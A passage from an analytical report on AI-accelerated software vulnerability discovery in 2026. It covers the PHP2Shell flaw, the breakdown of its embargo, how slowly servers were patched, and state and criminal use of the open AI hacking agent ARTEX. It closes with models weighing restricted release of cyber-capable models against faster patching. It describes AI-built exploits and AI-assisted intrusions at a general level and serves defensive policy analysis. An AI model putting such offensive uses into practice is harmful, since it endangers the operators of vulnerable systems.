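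PHP's developers released their fixes 71 days after Calif's report of August 11. OpenAI attributed the delay to the difficulty of the work, which required major changes to PHP's engine. Many websites depend on this code, and a careless change could have broken existing programs or given attackers a new way to crash servers. Some proposed fixes would also have forced other developers to change their PHP extensions.

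These problems had held up the repair before Calif arrived. The security team had sought a consensus among developers but could not choose between several proposals, and work stalled. The Foundation called this a "structural failure" of its decision-making and resources. It is now changing its rules so that developers can decide by majority vote and its leaders step in earlier on hard problems. A model could not have chosen between the proposals for them, but if one had built a working exploit in 2024, that might have settled the disagreement.

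The Foundation also has only one full-time employee, its executive director Elizabeth Barron, who works with 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). About 15 people from PHP, Calif, Wiz and elsewhere worked on the emergency repair and were in touch almost daily for several weeks. AI helped them check reports and reproduce attacks, but people judged the results and chose the repair.

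Funding had begun to increase before the emergency. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new security team and a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security. It said one reason was that AI tools were finding flaws faster. Paying a few more developers would cost far less than taking thousands of websites offline for a day. But money alone might not have been enough in 2024, when the developers also had no way to settle a disagreement.

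Two days after the emergency fixes, PHP's developers disclosed a related flaw that also affected updated servers, though only in an unusual configuration. They fixed it on November 19 along with 17 others, and rated seven of the 18 critical (Infosecurity Magazine, *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). They fixed more flaws that day than the 15 they had published from July until the Foundation's review. The security firm Depthfirst had used AI models tuned for cybersecurity to find one of the seven critical flaws.

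### Warning defenders without warning attackers

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In the N-day experiments by Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic, AI turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of the 21 Windows fixes described earlier into working exploits. Website owners therefore have to install a fix before an attacker finishes studying it, which a model can do overnight.

For this reason PHP's developers gave the fixes in secret to some of the companies that distribute PHP, so that everyone could update at once on October 22. The secret held for about two months and then fell apart within a day. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, by a company that sells firewalls for websites, sets out the order of events, partly from the Foundation's review:

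- On October 20, at about 15:00 Universal Time, the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online, along with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0. The correct score was 9.2.
- At 19:30 the developers moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on October 21.
- At about 20:00 Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
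- At 07:41 the next morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, published versions that contained the fix, more than six hours early.

None of these people seems to have meant harm. A consultant who was among the first to post the reference numbers apologized and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several researchers before publishing and had told the group immediately. Rumors and a video were already circulating, so he had some reason to think the embargo had failed, but anyone could now compare Chainguard's packages with the old ones.

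Fastly saw the first tool named after PHP2Shell at 03:59 on October 21, eight hours after the video appeared and almost four hours before Chainguard's release. By 14:00 more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools, not all of them for attacks. About a third of the tools' traffic over the next day and a half was labeled as defensive, for instance as a check for whether a server had the fix, though attackers could use the same label.

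At least one outsider seems to have known about the flaw earlier. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that on October 17 Amazon recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell against one of its honeypots, decoy servers that attract attackers. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Either somebody leaked the details several days before the public leaks, or somebody else found the flaw. Barron said nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix came out, which may still be true of real servers.

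Long embargoes are risky because someone may leak the flaw or an attacker may find it independently. If each organization that gets an early warning has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 33 percent with 20 organizations and 87 percent with 100. If the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently is 5 percent each week, the chance that this happens within ten weeks is 40 percent. A project can shorten the embargo or tell fewer people, but then fewer defenders will be ready when the fix comes out.

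Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes OpenAI's response, a plan for flaws that affect many products at once. The maintainers of the flawed software and a few partners would first confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use frontier models to look for ways around the fix. They would then warn selected organizations, involve governments, warn more distributors and operators, and keep helping after the fix is released. An organization would hear earlier if it protects many others, needs a long time to prepare and can keep a secret. Each organization would get only the details it needs.

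The last rule seems the most useful, since a hosting company can prepare for an update without seeing a working exploit. The plan would not have prevented every leak in October. Calif was one of the discoverers, so it would have had the exploit under any rules, and the consultant only repeated some reference numbers. OpenAI asks how long embargoes should last and how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks, but does not answer either question in its plan.

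### Installing the fix

Attackers and curious researchers moved quickly once the fix was public. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell before the announcement, tens of thousands within 45 minutes of it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. Britain's NCSC advised organizations that could not update to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, several Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

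For a website on a current version of PHP, the update was small and should have taken minutes. But many owners rented space on a shared server and had to wait for the hosting company to install it. Others ran PHP 8.1 or older, which PHP's developers no longer update. According to Tom's Hardware, nearly 73 percent of PHP installations were no longer supported, and 7.7 percent of PHP websites still used version 5, which lost support in 2018.

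The developers took the unusual step of publishing minimal repairs for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) explains that these were for people who build the software from its source code, which the owner of a small online shop is unlikely to do. Some Linux distributors and support companies repair old versions for their customers, so some of the 73 percent were protected. The rest could change settings to block known attacks on PHP, but the developers warned that only an update would make a server safe. The group without regular fixes will soon grow, because support for version 8.2 ends on December 31, 2026.

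On November 19, 29 days after the release, more than half of the over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). The number is approximate at best. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers were unreliable and that external scans misclassified some patched servers as unpatched and some unpatched servers as patched. A distributor may patch an old version without changing its number, and some servers do not show a version number.

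So far the damage has been much smaller than the number of open servers would suggest. Three weeks after the release, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Part of the reason may be address space layout randomization, another layer of defense that can help protect servers while their owners are still installing a fix. It moves a program's code and data to a different place in memory each time the program runs. An exploit that works in a demonstration often fails against it, and an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target. Hacktron adds that criminals find it difficult to make money from much of what they could steal.

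That protection was only partial. Check Point, which makes security equipment, traced attacks on its own products to October 30 and found that the intruders had installed backdoors and destructive tools. By mid-November, suspected Chinese hackers had used PHP2Shell to breach a network affiliated with the US government, and another security firm had identified dozens of compromised firewalls.

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 percent of known flaws. He sees no sign that this share is rising, but exploits now arrive faster. A demonstration exploit used to take a month or two to appear and another month or two to reach criminals' toolkits, and each step now takes hours or days. If owners could tell which flaws attackers would exploit, they could leave most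 of the others for later. PHP2Shell was one of the exploited flaws, and owners could tell that it was urgent, but a month was still too short for perhaps half of them to fix it.

Finding and fixing flaws can therefore use up most of the time that restricting access provides. If a new closed model had appeared on the day Calif began its audit, and an open-weight model had matched it as quickly as GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, attackers would have had the open-weight model 143 days later, on December 20. By November 19, 112 of those days had passed and perhaps half of the servers still had no fix. Defenders actually had less time than this, because GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale before the audit began.

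### When a fast update is the wrong answer

Daniel thinks companies can no longer spend as long testing every fix as they used to. Whether he is right depends on what damage a bad update would do.

Suppose an online shop can install a fix at once, with a 1 percent chance of causing a $200,000 outage, for an expected cost of $2,000. Testing the fix for two weeks first would avoid the outage but add a 1 percent chance of a $5 million attack, for an expected cost of $50,000, so the shop should install it at once. Now suppose an untested fix has a 5 percent chance of stopping a water plant's pumps, at a cost of $10 million, and waiting two weeks to test it adds a 0.5 percent chance of a $20 million attack. The expected cost is $500,000 for installing at once and $100,000 for waiting, so the plant should test first.

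Faster discovery and repair therefore help the shop much more than the plant. The plant also depends more on its suppliers. Commercial products can contain PHP without their owners knowing, and MeriTalk notes that federal agencies had to ask software suppliers, hosting companies and contractors which systems were vulnerable. An operator with a sealed industrial controller likewise has to ask its supplier whether the controller is vulnerable.

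Many attacks on such operators do not require an unknown flaw. The attacks on small water systems in Minnesota in July 2026 exploited basic configuration weaknesses. A utility can correct a bad setting without waiting for a patch, but somebody has to notice the setting and know how to change it safely. Even PHP2Shell did most of its early damage through a configuration mistake. The confirmed break-ins that ITPro described mainly involved Palo Alto firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet.

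According to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站*, OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidies pays for models that look for flaws, monitor systems and help after an attack, with priority given to operators like these. Split equally among the nearly 7,800 organizations enrolled in CISA's free scanning, the money would come to about $128,000 each. That would buy a lot of computing, but it would not provide a technician. OpenAI says the water utilities it helped used its models partly to check their settings. For a small utility, that is probably a better use of a model than searching for new flaws.

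OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should be allowed to exploit a flaw to repair systems they own or are authorized to manage but can no longer log in to. It imagines a service that continuously scans the whole internet and either alerts the owners of vulnerable websites or repairs the websites itself. Automatically repairing an abandoned web server is probably better than leaving it to criminals, but updating a pump controller without testing the update on site could shut off the water, as an attack would.

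## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access

When everyone gets a stronger model, attackers and defenders both find more flaws. Who gains more depends on how many flaws only the attackers find, how many machines get each fix in time, and how much harm attackers do with the flaws that remain. In theory, attackers may gain more at first and defenders later. In autumn 2026, researchers disclosed far more flaws than before, and security firms probably handled more break-ins. There is much less evidence that severe damage increased, apart from one enormous theft.

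### Why attack may gain first and defense later

Scholars of international relations use the term "offense-defense balance" for how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the idea to Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 to help explain when states fight. If defending is easier than attacking, neither side has much reason to attack. In cybersecurity, the term covers several outcomes, including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do and how much inconvenience defenders accept. These can move in opposite directions, as when a bank disconnects half its systems and may suffer less damage but much more inconvenience.

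In 2021 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. They argued that, for attacks that exploit software flaws, more investment helps attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

Suppose a program has ten flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, and each side has the same probability p of finding any given flaw. Defenders immediately fix whatever they find, so a flaw is useful to attackers only if they find it and the defenders miss it. The expected number of such flaws is therefore 10p(1 − p).

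| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected flaws useful to attackers | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When neither side searches much, attackers usually find nothing. As both search harder, attackers begin to find flaws, most of which defenders still miss. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, defenders catch more and more of what attackers find. But one missed flaw may be enough for an attack, and in a program with ten flaws, the attackers' chance of having one stays above half until each side finds about 93 percent. Bigger programs are harder to protect. With 100 flaws, attackers would still have a 63 percent chance of holding a useful one when each side finds 99 percent.

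The example also assumes that every machine gets every fix. If only a share s of machines gets each fix in time, attackers can use an expected 10p(1 − sp) flaws against a typical machine. When 90 percent of machines get each fix, this number peaks at about 2.8 as both sides search more, then falls to 1 when they find everything. If only half do, it keeps rising until it reaches five. In this model, more searching by both sides eventually helps defenders only if more than half of machines get fixes in time. Perhaps half of the exposed PHP servers were still unpatched after four weeks.

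Programmers also keep writing new code, so the stock of flaws is not really finite. Michael Daniel, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator, hopes that within two or three years developers will check software with AI tools before they release it, according to Khaleej Times. Defenders could then search new code before attackers can. Daniel describes the present period as a "great cleansing forest fire of old software", a phrase he borrows from Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency.

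The same arithmetic explains the appeal of giving defenders a strong model first. If defenders find 90 percent of the ten flaws while attackers find 10 percent, attackers can expect 0.1 useful flaws. If both sides find 90 percent, attackers can expect 0.9, the same as when both found 10 percent. But the advantage shrinks if the approved defenders are too few to search as thoroughly as a larger group would.

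### Advantages that AI could strengthen

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers, along with 48 other claims about cyber conflict. He considered how AI might change each one and identified 44 likely effects. He concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer, and calls his individual judgments preliminary.

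One advantage on his list is that defenders choose which software to run and how to connect their machines. AI can make it cheaper to rewrite an old program or remove a service that nobody uses, and an attacker who had studied the old setup would have to start again.

Defenders can also observe their own networks, whereas an intruder at first sees only the machine he has broken into. A model could read every login record each night, which few organizations could pay people to do. Defenders can run a large model locally, next to their data, while an intruder has to work through a hidden connection or install tools that somebody might notice.

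Defenders also have the advantage of operating legally. A hospital can buy software openly, hire consultants and ask the police for help, but a criminal has to hide. Closed models strengthen this advantage because the developer can ban a criminal's account, while open-weight models weaken it.

Attackers have the advantage of choosing their targets, and AI makes it easy to search thousands of companies for one that left an old server online. They can also use a model before it is reliable enough for defense. A criminal can profit from a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital can't use one that wrongly disconnects a patient monitor every week.

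Bureaucracy slows defenders as well. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, but a city government may first need a budget, a legal review and a contract. Defenders are also vulnerable because many organizations depend on the same suppliers. An attacker who breaks into one supplier may be able to reach hundreds of its customers, and AI agents can work through them before the supplier cuts off access.

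Most of the attackers' advantages take effect as soon as a model is available, while defenders have to rebuild, install or approve something first. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's expectation that attackers gain first. It also suggests that this early advantage will last longest against organizations with old equipment and slow procurement.

### More flaws in public

Security professionals called the period "Black October" because so many serious incidents and disclosures came in quick succession. One was PHP2Shell, and GitLab, a service programmers use to store and manage code, also fixed a flaw of the highest possible severity. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that a researcher also reported weak keys in certificates from the company eMudhra, which could have let criminals impersonate legitimate websites.

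Google's threat intelligence group found that the monthly rate of public disclosures of flaws had doubled during 2026 because of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, which addressed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Anthropic's Claude. September had already set the record for disclosures in a month, according to Dagher and Xiao's Mint piece.

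These numbers mostly measure how hard people are looking for flaws. If a researcher reports a flaw and every user installs the fix, the count goes up and everyone is safer. Daniel adds that many reports concern flaws that aren't real or software that isn't connected to the internet. But attackers also learn of a flaw from each real disclosure, and some owners won't fix it in time.

Daniel's estimate that attackers exploit only 5 or 6 percent of flaws helps separate the two effects. Suppose researchers disclose 4,000 flaws a month and attackers exploit 200 of them, or 5 percent. If disclosures double and the share stays the same, attackers will exploit 400. If attackers can't exploit more than 200 because they are too busy, the share will fall to 2.5 percent.

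By Daniel's account, attackers also now do in hours or days what used to take them months. Help Net Security's *Medusa ransomware gang has hit over 500 organizations, CISA warns* (2026) gives an example from a US government advisory. Medusa's members use newly announced exploits within 24 hours, although the agencies saw no sign that the group develops its own zero-days. The advisory drew on FBI investigations up to April 2026, so open-weight models as strong as Mythos Preview cannot explain that speed. Such models could still let more groups work as fast.

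### What AI did in the attacks

Microsoft gave the most detailed account of an AI-assisted campaign on October 21, when it reported that a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had targeted hundreds of organizations. China rejected the accusation. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents carry out many of the steps of a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a network. ARTEX works with any AI model, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise*.

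ARTEX helped the group attempt many break-ins, but most failed. Between October 10 and 14, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones.

The group did much better with stolen credentials from ConnectWise, an IT company whose backup service already had permission to enter its customers' Microsoft accounts. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that the group gained privileged access to cloud systems at multiple organizations, sometimes in less than three hours. Microsoft cautioned that a successful login does not prove data theft.

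The group gained access with stolen credentials and used AI to work faster and at a larger scale. Neither operation required a model that could build browser exploits, so withholding Mythos-class models would probably not have stopped the group. Better control over what suppliers can do inside their customers' accounts might have stopped it.

ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw an open tool. Its developer shut the project down, but thousands of copies were already circulating, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. Microsoft later named more state-backed groups that used it and reported that criminals did too. Unidentified attackers who stole data from three US intelligence agencies, including the CIA, apparently also used it.

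In November the FBI issued its own warning that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August in finance, manufacturing, healthcare and telecommunications. The FBI also identified attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which attackers stole the information of about 67,000 customers, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026).

The ransomware group SafePay is weaker evidence of an AI-driven surge. On October 20, American, German and British agencies said it had compromised at least 600 critical infrastructure organizations. Dagher and Xiao present this as part of the autumn wave, but Infosecurity Magazine's *SafePay Has Compromised 600 Critical Infrastructure Victims Worldwide* (2026) dates the total from August 2024, which works out to about 23 victims a month. SafePay was already the most active ransomware group in May 2026, by one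 security firm's count. Its methods include using exposed passwords, guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in devices at the edge of a network. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't mention AI, and although SafePay may have used it, the number of victims isn't evidence that it helped.

The evidence on other cases varies just as much. The Center for AI Safety cites a Reuters report that a criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies autonomously, which is direct evidence of automation if the report is right. After an attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets, many people suspected AI, but nobody publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security firm Claroty then used AI to build working exploits for the same refrigerators in 28 minutes, for about $6, which shows how easily an attacker could have used AI but not that one did.

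### Whether the damage grew

Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, and most reported more breaches. The figures below are from the Reuters story as published in The Business Times, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

| Firm | Reported change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers | Not stated |
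| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

So many firms reported increases that the number of incidents probably rose. The size of the rise is much less certain, because the firms counted different things. Calls also go up when customers are frightened, as they had good reason to be during the PHP emergency. Some victims called several firms before finding one with time to help. Sygnia says it turned away as many victims on October 29 alone as it had from January to June, and each of them may appear in another firm's count. The firms also sell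 protection against the threat they described.

Rapid7's answer is the most useful for judging damage because it separates severe incidents from the rest. Christiaan Beek, a vice-president there, said minor intrusions were spiking while severe ones stayed level, and he was wary of the idea that AI was overwhelming defenders. But Rapid7 is only one firm. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23 percent more hours, so its average incident took more work.

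Attackers may also have lacked the time to extort all their victims. Sygnia's chief executive said that when one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had time. AI may have made break-ins easier, but not yet negotiations with victims. If so, damage could catch up with the number of intrusions once criminals automate the rest of their work.

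Also on October 29, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. PYMNTS puts the figure at $6.3 billion and calls it a record. That one theft could outweigh thousands of ordinary ransomware attacks in any estimate of October's losses. The Business Times mentions the theft alongside the AI-driven surge but gives no evidence that the thieves used AI.

The survey covers only October, so it can't show whether the increase continued. On November 23, the security company Wiz said requests to investigate suspected breaches had tripled, but that figure also counts suspicions rather than confirmed harm.

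### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Shortly before the worst of Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new level of risk. He had been more cautious about Mythos in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, where he called the danger to computer infrastructure far more tangible than earlier worries about open models.

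He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model with about the same hacking ability as Mythos Preview.
2. Anyone had been able to download it for more than a month.
3. There was little public evidence that much had changed.
4. Therefore, an open release of Mythos Preview would not have been a disaster either.

Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, returned to the claim on October 30 and compared it with predictions others had made in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had warned that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes about AI, had predicted chaos from a flood of zero-days. Lambert thinks Wiblin and Anthropic exaggerated. He finds Mowshowitz more reasonable, but says the chaos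 had so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

Anthropic's prediction is harder to test than Wiblin's. Anthropic said only that the harm could be severe and gave no date, so an autumn without severe harm hardly contradicts it. Wiblin predicted disaster more firmly, but he didn't say how soon it would come.

Lambert largely stands by his claim but says he is nervous about it, and he stresses that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for that. He also gives more credit to people who had described a new period of instability without predicting collapse. He sees a big difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

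He uses an experiment by Epoch AI to illustrate why a flaw doesn't automatically lead to harm. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site and then make use of the stolen files. This is a fair point, although criminals already know how to send people to malicious websites.

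Lambert's argument overlooks the difference between an open release in April and one in August. In April, almost none of the flaws found by Mythos Preview had a fix, but by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Glasswing's partners had been finding and repairing flaws for almost five months. An open release in April would have given attackers the same tools against less prepared defenders. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 are therefore evidence about releasing such a model after defenders have had a head start, and supporters of temporary restriction could even cite them as a sign that it worked.

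Black October doesn't refute Lambert either. Although it began about a month after GLM-5.3's release, researchers found PHP2Shell with a closed model, attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and Beek described his firm's figures as part of "a year-long climb". GLM-5.3 may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from the timing alone.

### What a quiet few months can prove

A more basic problem for Lambert is that a few months without disaster are weak evidence about rare but severe events. Suppose a cyber disaster, such as a week-long regional blackout, happens on average once every 20 years, and an open release makes it ten times as frequent, or once every two years. The chance of no disaster in the first two months would still be 92 percent, compared with 99 percent without the release. Someone who initially thought the tenfold increase was 50 percent likely should, after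 those two months, lower that estimate only to about 48 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take about six and a half years without a disaster.

The quiet months are much stronger evidence against bolder predictions. If disasters happened once a month on average, the chance of two months without one would be only 14 percent. Someone who had given that rate a 50 percent chance of being right, with one disaster every 20 years as the alternative, should now give it about 12 percent. Lambert's evidence therefore weakens the claim that a Mythos-class open release would quickly cripple society, but it barely affects the claim that such releases make a rare catastrophe more likely.

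In *AI #192*, written the day before Lambert's revision, Mowshowitz argues that security testers and other well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important hacks so far. There had been little major damage, but he thinks this is "borrowed time". If he is right, damage has been low partly because well-meaning people found the flaws first, and criminals may be first to find some of the next ones.

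Still, people can defend almost any prediction of a rare disaster by saying that it hasn't had time to happen. ChinaTalk's interview with Joshua Saxe, *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never arrived. Saxe thinks AI has so far favored defenders, by helping them repair flaws en masse and monitor networks better. But he also expects states to train open-weight models into far more powerful cyber weapons.

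Predictions with dates are more useful. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many participants at a small conference in mid-October expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. Some feared that people might have to assume attackers control any internet-connected phone. Researchers can check these forecasts between April and October 2027 if someone first defines "severely hostile".

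### The data that would settle the question

Severe intrusions, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough to measure within months. Researchers could follow the same group of organizations before and after an open-weight release, which would avoid the double counting in surveys of security firms. If 2 percent of organizations suffer a severe intrusion each year, a group of 10,000 would average 50 per quarter. A rise from 50 to 75 would be hard to attribute to chance, which would produce a change that large only about one time in 40, but a rise to 55 could easily be chance.

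They would also have to subtract the existing trend. If intrusions were already growing by 3 percent a month, they would be about 13 percent higher after four months even if the new model had no effect. Comparing several releases would help, because a jump after each would be harder to explain as coincidence than a single jump after GLM-5.3.

Attempted and successful intrusions should be counted separately. If attempts triple from 1,000 to 3,000 while the success rate falls from 3 to 1.5 percent, successful intrusions rise from 30 to 45. Defenders would be stopping a larger share of attacks, but more organizations would be breached. For each successful intrusion, investigators should record whether the attacker used a stolen password, an N-day or a zero-day, and, if they can find out, which AI model the attacker used. A rise in intrusions through stolen passwords would be little evidence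 of the effect of models that build exploits.

The value of faster detection depends mostly on how fast attackers move. Storm-0940 sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. Cutting the usual detection time from ten days to five would not have prevented that, but cutting it from five hours to two might have.

Losses are the most direct measure of harm, but they take a long time to appear. SafePay is believed to have attacked the business services firm Conduent in November 2024, and Conduent did not agree to an $80 million settlement until October 2026. Insurers could publish early estimates and correct them later. They should report the median loss as well as the total, so that one theft the size of Binance's doesn't obscure changes in typical losses.

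OpenAI and Anthropic could measure how much defenders gain from access by comparing organizations they approved early with similar ones still waiting. If the approved organizations suffered fewer severe intrusions after the next open-weight release, wider access for defenders would be quite valuable. If there were no difference, those defenders probably needed something other than the models.

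## When each strategy works: a calculation

Restriction gives defenders time, and hardening determines how much they get done in it. A simple formula can illustrate how the two interact. The formula is original to this report, and two of its four inputs are assumptions.

Suppose a developer gives a new closed model to approved defenders on day 0, and they immediately find a set of serious flaws with it. Four quantities then decide how many systems are still open to attack when attackers get a comparable model:

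- **L** is the delay, in days, before attackers get the capability.
- **d** is the time from finding the flaws to releasing fixes.
- **h** is the half-life of installation, the time in which half of the remaining fixable systems install the fixes.
- **u** is the share of systems that nobody can fix, for example because the manufacturer has closed.

If L is longer than d, the share still exposed when attackers arrive is:

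u + (1 − u) × 2^(−(L − d)/h)

If L is shorter than d, there are no fixes yet and every system is exposed.

In this example, L is 143 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. The delay d is 71 days, the time PHP's developers needed to release their fixes after Calif's report. The values of h, 30 days, and u, 0.1, are assumptions. Owners then have 72 days, or 2.4 half-lives, to install the fixes, after which about 19 percent of the fixable systems still lack them. Those are 17 percent of all systems. Together with the 10 percent that nobody can fix, 27 percent of all systems remain unfixed.

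| Situation | Exposed if u = 0.1 | Exposed if u = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 27% | 51% |
| Sixty more days of restriction | 14% | 43% |
| Installation twice as fast (h = 15) | 13% | 42% |
| Sixty more days of restriction, but installation twice as slow (h = 60) | 30% | 53% |
| Half of the unfixable systems isolated | 22% | 31% |

Restricting access for sixty more days reduces exposure about as much as doubling the speed of installation. But if the rules that add those days also keep many defenders from using the model, and installation takes twice as long as a result, more systems are exposed than at the start. For industrial equipment, where u might be 0.4, neither more time nor faster installation can bring exposure below 40 percent.

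### Are the assumed values realistic?

The 30-day half-life fits the PHP emergency. At that rate, 56 percent of servers would still be exposed 29 days after the release, and Censys put the real share at more than half.

The formula also roughly fits a much larger set of records. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* tracks flaws that CISA lists as already exploited, using more than a billion records from over 10,000 organizations. In 2025, 35 percent of the affected systems were still vulnerable four weeks after the listing, 21 percent after 13 weeks and 9 percent after a year. The formula gives 57 percent after four weeks, which is too high, and 21 percent after 13, which matches the records. Qualys sells tools for fixing such flaws, but Verizon used the same data in its yearly report on breaches.

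Other measurements show slower patching. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. With h at 43, exposure would be 38 percent instead of 27. Owners have good reason to patch flaws faster when attackers are already using them. For flaws in general, Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* found a half-life of about 159 days across more than 500 firms, in somewhat older data, which would leave roughly three-quarters of systems exposed.

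The 10 percent for u is close to the 9 percent that Qualys found still open after a year. That share had fallen by only 0.7 percentage points in the previous 84 days, so owners had practically stopped fixing what remained.

The 40 percent for industrial equipment is a guess. *Launched*, a summary by Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, says that 25 percent of security advisories for such equipment offered no patch or other mitigation. But that is a share of advisories rather than of machines, and many operators can't install the fixes that do exist.

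### When restriction pays

Restriction reduces exposure only if it lasts longer than it takes to prepare the fixes. Suppose attackers would get the capability after 30 days and the fixes would take 71 days to prepare. Extending the restriction by 30 days would still leave every system exposed when attackers get the capability. Extending it by 60 days would give owners 19 days to install the fixes, reducing exposure to 68 percent of systems. A shorter extension has some value because it postpones attacks, but attackers would then face the same defenses as before.

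The formula depends only on the difference between L and d, so releasing the fixes a day sooner is worth as much as restricting the model for an extra day. Solving the PHP project's staffing and decision-making problems would have been as good as a longer restriction, and it would also have helped against attackers whom no restriction could stop.

Halving h reduces exposure as much as doubling the time owners have to install the fixes, which here means 72 more days of restriction. It helps much less when the fixes come out late. If they came out only 10 days before attackers arrived, 81 percent of systems would be exposed. Halving h would reduce that to 67 percent, while 60 more days of restriction would reduce it to 28 percent. Longer restriction therefore helps more when the fixes have only just come out, and faster installation helps more when owners already have several months to install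 them.

Defenders also have to keep their access. Sixty extra days increase the time for installation from 72 days to 132, so the extension backfires if it makes installation take more than 1.83 times as long. If it also delays the release of fixes, each day of delay cancels one of the days gained.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory chooses how many weeks the defender alone can use its new model. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for people to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. In their calculation, giving Mythos Preview to the defender first reduces attacks by about 23 percent compared with giving it to both sides at once. Giving it to nobody leaves both sides with the older model,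 so the defender has no advantage.

The best head start was 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 weeks for two, because the defender could take only one step a week. Twenty-four weeks is 168 days, somewhat longer than the 143 days defenders had before GLM-5.3. Since the best head start grew with the number of flaws, developers probably can't hold a model back long enough for an overworked team to repair hundreds of them, though Landolt and colleagues modeled at most three.

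Their inputs are also weak. GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates for each step by playing five imaginary experts. In the game, every machine is patched within nine weeks of a fix being released, whereas Qualys found 21 percent still unpatched after 13 weeks. The useful result is that the defender gains from being ahead of the attacker, not simply from having a better model. The exact number of weeks is much less reliable.

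### When hardening pays

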